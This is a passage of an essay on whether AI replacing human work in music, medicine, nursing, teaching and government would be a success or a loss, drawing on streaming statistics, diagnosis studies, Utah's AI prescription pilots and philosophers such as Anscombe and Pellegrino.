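A machine might also become a real partner in the exchange. Chiang is sure that ChatGPT has no intention to communicate, but whether later systems have experiences is an open question. If one of them had something of its own to say, its audience would be in touch with somebody, though not a human. If humans were replaced, AI systems could be the audience. The models that Haverals tested favored writing labeled as human even more than people did, but they were reacting to the label and may have felt nothing about the writing.

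People can go on making art for its own sake, as they still weave by hand, but a takeover would remove much of the paid work that lets them spend their lives on it, and perhaps much of their audience.

### Listeners and artists in late 2026

Recorded music has the clearest figures, because the French streaming service Deezer scans what people upload. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (July 2026) puts the share of new tracks that were entirely AI-made at about half, and RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) gives the number as 90,000 a day. At three minutes each, one day's AI-made tracks would take more than six months to play continuously.

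Song (2026), writing for the South Korean news site Wikitree, puts AI-generated tracks' share of listening on Deezer at between 1 and 3 per cent. Deezer is partly responsible, since it keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so the low share does not show what people would choose if the service treated all music alike. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the total number of these tracks had passed 42 million by October and announces a switch that will let users remove AI music from their searches.

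Many listeners do not know that they already have AI-made music in their playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos conducted for Deezer. Of those who use streaming services, 74 per cent thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Among more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one such track. These are different groups, and a single track is enough to count, so the gap between belief and fact is probably smaller than the two figures suggest. Deezer also advertises its ability to detect AI music, so it stands to gain if people worry about it.

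In the same survey, 45 per cent of listeners find it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54 per cent find it unacceptable to create a whole track with little human involvement. This distinction is close to the test of whose decisions the work depends on. Eighty per cent want labels on AI music, including music that people made with AI's help. A single label would apply both to a singer who used software to balance the drums and to a track that nobody wrote, so listeners would learn little from it about whether the music came from a person.

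Income is harder to connect to AI, because artists were getting poorer before image generators existed. A survey by researchers at the University of Glasgow put British visual artists' median earnings from their art at about £12,500 in 2024, roughly 40 per cent less than in 2010. Professional authors' median income from writing fell from £12,330 in 2006 to £7,000 in 2022. The economists Demirci, Hannane and Zhu provide better evidence of AI's effect by comparing job postings on a large online freelance marketplace. In 2022 and 2023, after image generators appeared but while they still drew hands badly, employers posted 17 per cent fewer image-creation jobs than the trend in manual jobs would have predicted.

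The US National Endowment for the Arts surveys public participation in the arts about every five years. In 2022, about half of American adults had made or performed some kind of art in the past year. The survey took place in July, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so it is a useful baseline but doesn't yet show AI's effect on amateurs. The next survey will matter more for judging art's future than any count of uploads, because Deezer's upload figures would not capture a teenager who gives up the guitar when software starts finishing her songs.

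## Medicine: when the description decides the kind

People often want different things from art because some enjoy works and others make them, but in medicine one person can want several things in the same hour.

An oncologist sees a sixty-year-old man with colon cancer. She chooses his chemotherapy, enrols him in a study of how tumours spread, tells his wife what to expect over the next few months, and lets a trainee examine him. She keeps what he tells her confidential, as doctors have promised to do since antiquity. Each of these is a true description of what she is doing, but the two questions that separate a cancer laboratory from a choir do not have the same answers for all five.

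| What she is doing | A machine delivers the outcome: success? | Outcome secure, no person takes up the work: failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending this man's cancer | Yes | No |
| Finding out how tumours spread | Yes, if an answer on file is enough | No, unless people have to understand it |
| Caring for him and his wife | No, if care has to come from somebody who minds what happens to them | Yes, for as long as he is ill |
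| Training the next doctors | Yes, if an AI tutor can teach them | No, provided that somebody still learns |
| Keeping up a profession with its own ethics | No | Yes |

Ending the cancer is a result project, and keeping up the profession is a participation project. The other cases are harder to classify. As in mathematics, research on how tumours spread might aim at a reliable answer or at people who understand it. Caring for this man and his wife needs people but no successors, because the work ends when he recovers or dies. Training produces doctors. An AI tutor might do all the teaching, but the trainee has to do the learning herself, and there is little point in it unless someone will want a human doctor later.

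### Anscombe's pump

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained in *Intention* (1957) how a single action can have many true descriptions. In her example, a man works the handle of a pump that supplies a house with drinking water from a source somebody has poisoned. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, filling the tank and poisoning the household. He makes no separate movement for each of these, so Anscombe counts them as four descriptions of one action.

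She then asks which of them he intends. Her test is whether the question "Why are you doing that?" applies, in the sense of asking for his reason. He can say that he is pumping to fill the tank. His arm may also be casting an odd shadow on the rockery, but if somebody asks why he is making that shadow, he can answer that he didn't know he was. The action is intentional under one description but not the other. Likewise, if he doesn't know about the poison, he is poisoning the household, but not intentionally.

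All five of the oncologist's descriptions pass this test, because she has a reason for each. Anscombe was writing about actions, but success also depends on the description. The man at the pump succeeds in filling the tank as soon as it is full, but a man who meant to kill the household succeeds only if somebody drinks the water. Likewise, the oncologist can fail to end the cancer and still care for her patient very well.

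Anscombe could rely largely on the man's own answer to settle what he was doing. Medicine has millions of practitioners with different reasons, so asking them can't settle what it is for. Her idea explains how one activity can be both kinds of project at once, but a health minister can't tell from it which description to use when deciding whether a machine may take over the work.

### Looking for the right description

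The founder's description works well for a young project with a clear purpose, such as Jenner's plan to wipe out smallpox. It works less well for medicine, which has no founder, or for an old hospital. Rahere, a courtier of Henry I, founded St Bartholomew's in London in 1123, next to a priory, and founders of medieval hospitals commonly expected the patients to pray for their souls. A surgeon who works there today and never thinks about Rahere's soul is not neglecting any part of the job.

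The participants' own idea of failure seems a better guide, and it gives the right answer for choirs, but participants can mistake a threat to their own position for a threat to the work. In February 1948 British doctors voted by more than eight to one against the National Health Service as the government then planned it. Many thought it would destroy their independence and the profession with it. The government made some concessions, most doctors joined when the service opened that July, and medicine continued.

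The need that justifies taxpayers' spending on medicine does not settle what counts as medicine. If medicine were whatever gives people the health they need, it would include Joseph Bazalgette's sewers, which did more to end cholera in Victorian London than any doctor did, though Bazalgette was an engineer. It would also exclude the work of a hospice nurse, who cannot restore anyone's health. We could widen the need to include comfort in dying, but then we would already be deciding what medicine is for instead of deriving it from the need.

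That leaves the history of medicine. For most of it, doctors could cure very little, so they mostly sat with people, predicted how the illness would go and eased what they could. Judging by that record, care looks more like the point of medicine than cure does. But doctors also bled their patients for more than two thousand years, and medicine got better when they stopped. When doctors in Toronto first gave insulin to a dying boy in 1922, they did something almost none of their predecessors could have done, yet hardly anybody would call it a departure from medicine.

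### Whether medicine has an end of its own

The American physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino thought this search was misdirected. In *The Internal Morality of Clinical Medicine* (2001), he argued that the ends of medicine lie in what happens when a sick person meets a healer. In his account, the patient is ill, and so is anxious and dependent. The healer professes to be able to help, which Pellegrino took literally as a public promise. Together they arrive at an act of medicine, a healing action that is technically right and also good for this particular patient. He distinguished these ends, which doctors discover, from goals, which people set and can change.

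Robert Veatch replied in the same year, in *The Impossibility of a Morality Internal to Medicine*. He argued that doctors cannot work out what is good for patients just by examining their own practice, because that depends on what is good for people generally, and doctors have no special authority on that question. In his view, the ends of medicine have to come from society or from a religious or philosophical tradition. Ordinary practice gives him some support, since healthy people ask doctors for contraception, straighter noses and certificates of fitness to drive a lorry. Pellegrino could say that a doctor who signs the certificate is using medical skill for another purpose, but he would have to say the same about much of a doctor's normal work.

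Veatch's side has its own awkward case in 1970s Soviet psychiatry. Psychiatrists there diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals, as the state wanted. Colleagues abroad accused them of betraying medicine, not just of being bad citizens, and that charge is hard to make sense of if medicine has only the ends that a society gives it. Veatch could reply that the Soviet state was not the same as Soviet society, or that any decent person, doctor or not, would recognise the wrong.

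The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, brought together researchers from 14 countries, who negotiated a list of four goals for medicine and published it in 1996. The goals are preventing disease and promoting health; relieving pain and suffering; curing the sick and caring for those who can't be cured; and avoiding early death while making a peaceful death possible. The list does not include keeping doctors employed or having doctors at all.

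The dispute affects whether machines could replace human practitioners. If society sets the ends, a society that wants only cures can vote for medicine without human practitioners, and one that wants a human at the bedside can pay for that. If Pellegrino is right, somebody has to make the promise to help. An AI system can produce the words "I will help you", but its owner can withdraw the service next month, and it is unclear whether the system itself could ever answer for breaking its promise, whereas a doctor who breaks hers can at least feel ashamed.

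Pellegrino's account protects doctors less than they might expect, though, because it requires the healing action to be good for the patient. If a machine is much better at diagnosis, a doctor who refuses to use it breaks the promise that makes her a doctor.

### How good the machines are at diagnosis

Machines are now much better at some versions of this task. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of a system called MAI-DxO. The researchers tested it on cases recast as step-by-step encounters, a method that *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced. The system starts with limited information, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decides when it has enough to make a diagnosis. It does this by simulating a panel of experts who revise their hypotheses together, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially'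 like a doctor* (2026).

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system reached the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians reached it in 36 per cent of cases with textbooks and the internet, and in 22 per cent without them. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

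An earlier round of the work had compared the system with 21 physicians who had no access to references. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the researchers had removed the books, colleagues and feedback that make up normal practice. The new study partly addresses this objection. Giving doctors the books raised their score by 14 points, which still left them far behind the system. However, they worked without the specialists they would normally consult, and the cases were of the kind that journals publish because they are unusual. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary practice, and there too the gap is 33 points.

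Simulated patients also describe themselves helpfully. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health unit, conceded a similar point about the multiple-choice tests that researchers used before: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an April study in which researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model records from actual emergency cases. One patient had a history of lupus that explained a heart problem. The model matched or beat the doctors. Microsoft now plans to test its system with patients at the same hospital. Neither study shows that anyone got better sooner, and as with drugs that AI discovers, a good deal can go wrong before a finding helps patients.

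AI has also taken on some of the paperwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that hospital doctors who used AI to write up their consultations reported spending up to 83 per cent less time on notes, and less burnout.

The oncologist's trainee may be worse off. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopy. Experienced doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The researchers did not assign clinics or patients at random, so a change in who came for tests may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, the clinics' work may have improved as a way of ending cancer, since the AI is there on most days, but it got worse as a way of keeping up a skilled profession.

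### What Utah calls a prescription

Utah's government has already had to choose between descriptions of an AI's medical work. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lawmakers created in 2024, can relax state rules for companies that want to try something new. In December 2025, the company Doctronic began a pilot in which AI renews patients' existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls these renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". Deseret News (2026) quotes a press release on the same programme that says the AI may "legally participate in medical decision-making".

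Renewing a prescription is both administrative work, which sounds like something any reliable machine could do, and medical decision-making, which sounds like a doctor's job. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were wary and that state and federal law technically did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not step in.

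In autumn 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The AI can prescribe only creams and similar treatments from a fixed list, and only to adults without severe acne. The pilot ends in October 2027.

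Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in the same article whether an AI tool may prescribe or only licensed human physicians may. She noted that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The answer will probably depend on what prescribing means. If it means matching a face and some clinical data to a suitable cream, the AI may already do it well, since Nolla says that clinicians agree with its system more than 96 per cent of the time. If it means that a person with a licence takes responsibility for a patient, the AI isn't prescribing.

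ASCO AI in Oncology also reports that about one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert", where they cannot easily see a clinician. For many of them, the alternative to an AI prescription is no prescription, so an account of medicine as a meeting of two people describes care they don't get.

### Why patients want a person

Patients want both things. Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients in 74 hospitals across 43 countries and published the results in JAMA Network Open in 2025. About 58 per cent had a generally positive view of AI in health care, but 73 per cent preferred physicians to lead the decisions, even if the decisions were slightly less accurate as a result. Among patients in the poorest health, 29 per cent held rather negative views of AI in health care, compared with 5 per cent of those in very good health.

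A patient who would give up a point or two of accuracy to have a doctor in charge might not give up thirty points. Fewer than half of the patients trusted AI to predict accurately how they would respond to treatment, so some probably wanted a doctor because they thought doctors were right more often. That reason will disappear if machines keep improving.

Other research suggests a reason that won't. Howcroft and colleagues (2025) combined studies that compared written replies to patients from AI chatbots and from health professionals. On average, raters found the chatbots more empathetic by roughly two points on a ten-point scale. Most raters were reading text and were not the patients. In nine experiments by Rubin and colleagues (2025), 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply. They rated the reply as more empathetic and supportive if they believed a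 human had sent it. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human.

A machine can supply the words, perhaps better ones, but people also want somebody to mean them. A woman learning that her cancer has come back might take the facts from a screen and still want to sit with someone who is sorry. It would be odd to say she had misjudged the quality of the information.

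Patients benefit partly from being cared for by a person, which gives human doctors and nurses a reason to have successors that doesn't depend on their own enjoyment of the work. But this reason only supports having as many human carers as patients want, when they want them. A profession that survived on those terms might do far less diagnosing than it does today.

### Lifting, washing and keeping company

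In nursing and care homes, most of the work is care. Giarmoleo and colleagues list the internal goods of nursing as a helping relationship, the use of skill and wisdom in looking after patients, and the feeling of being valued by patients and their relatives. They cite a 2025 study by Gumus and Alan, whose participants thought robotic nurses would help deliver care but doubted that the robots could show human empathy.

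Japan has tried care robots for longer than most countries. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots went on to employ more care workers and keep them longer. Staff shifted some of their effort to work that needed a human touch, and residents had fewer pressure sores and spent less time under restraint. Homes that buy robots may be better run in the first place, so the robots may not explain all of the improvement. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright watched a home test three robots, with less encouraging results. The carers gave up on a lifting machine within days because wheeling it from room to room took time they could have spent with residents. One resident grew so attached to a robot seal that she would not eat or go to bed without it.

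Those machines were primitive next to what laboratories can build now, so their clumsiness is a poor guide to the next ten years. The seal is more instructive because it did keep her calm, and the staff had to decide whether calm was what they were trying to give her. Some tasks don't raise that question. Turning someone in bed every two hours to prevent sores matters only for its result, and some people would much rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger. But a robot could not provide what a daughter provides by visiting on Sundays.

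### If anyone can redescribe anything

A sceptic will say that this makes the distinction useless. A cathedral's accountant can describe the choir as a supply of sacred music, in which case loudspeakers could replace it. A threatened laboratory can describe itself as a community of cancer researchers, so that no cure would finish its work. If every activity is a result project under one description and a participation project under another, people will pick the description that protects what they already wanted to protect, and the two questions will add only a respectable vocabulary.

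Anscombe considered a version of this move, in which a man pumping water he knows is poisoned tells himself that he only means to earn his pay. She called the idea that someone could choose his intentions by making a little speech to himself "obvious bosh". His intentions depend on what he knows and does, and on what he would do if things turned out differently.

We can check a description of a project in the same way, by supposing that the outcome it names has been fully achieved and asking what the people involved would regret losing. When the accountant installs perfect loudspeakers, the singers lose the singing, so "a supply of sacred music" left something out. But after a cure, though the laboratory's staff would miss their colleagues and salaries, hardly any of them would give up the cure to reopen the laboratory. So we have to ask both whether people would miss what they lost and whether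 they would give up the outcome to get it back.

The same check works on smaller tasks, such as renewing a prescription. A man who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for nine years would not mind losing the phone call to the surgery, but he might regret losing the appointment at which his doctor noticed that he had lost weight. Calling renewals "administrative work" describes the phone call fairly but leaves out the appointment, which is a reason to automate the renewals and keep a yearly visit.

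But the check doesn't always give one answer, because people regret different things. Somebody in rural Utah who gets acne cream in ten minutes may regret nothing, while a dermatologist regrets that nobody looked at the patient's moles, and neither is confused. Regret also depends on what people are used to. Young people in Val Camonica don't miss the place names that their grandparents mourn, and children who grow up with AI doctors may not miss human ones. Their contentment wouldn't show that nothing had been lost, because people can't regret what they never knew. It can also be hard to tell sorrow for the work from sorrow for oneself, as the British doctors' vote in 1948 shows.

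The check can rule out a description such as the accountant's, but it cannot rank the remaining ones, and in medicine there are usually several. It is therefore usually more useful to ask whether a particular part of medicine, such as reading a scan, breaking bad news or deciding when to stop treatment, needs human successors than whether medicine as a whole does. Tao's list of mathematicians' goals divides up mathematics in a similar way.

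The sceptic still has a fair point about power. When two descriptions both remain defensible, institutions will often adopt the one that saves money, because the hospital's budget officer takes part in the decision and the patients who would have wanted company do not.

### Classrooms and parliaments

Whether teaching needs human successors also depends on how its aim is described. If the aim is for a child to master long division, an AI tutor that achieves this has succeeded. But Giarmoleo and colleagues cite the argument that teaching also means understanding pupils in their social surroundings, and schools bring children up among other people. When schools closed during the pandemic, many pupils who kept up with their lessons online still missed school badly. They missed other children more than they missed teachers, so this supports keeping pupils together in classrooms more clearly than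 it supports keeping human teachers. A separate argument for human teachers is that a child may come to love history because an adult in the room obviously does.

Much government work is valued for its result. A pensioner wants the right sum on the right day and does not care who calculated it. An executive order by Utah's governor calls for AI in state agencies to be human-guided and for staff to be trained. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the order as establishing a "pro-human" approach. Rules like these can keep someone available to explain a refusal, which pensioners do care about.

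Making the law is harder to hand over. A good enough model might find out which candidates voters prefer more cheaply than an election does, but even if it predicted every seat correctly, no citizen would have chosen the people who sat in parliament. Redescription is also more dangerous in government than in hospitals, because the people who would gain from calling an election a survey may be the ones who decide whether to hold it.
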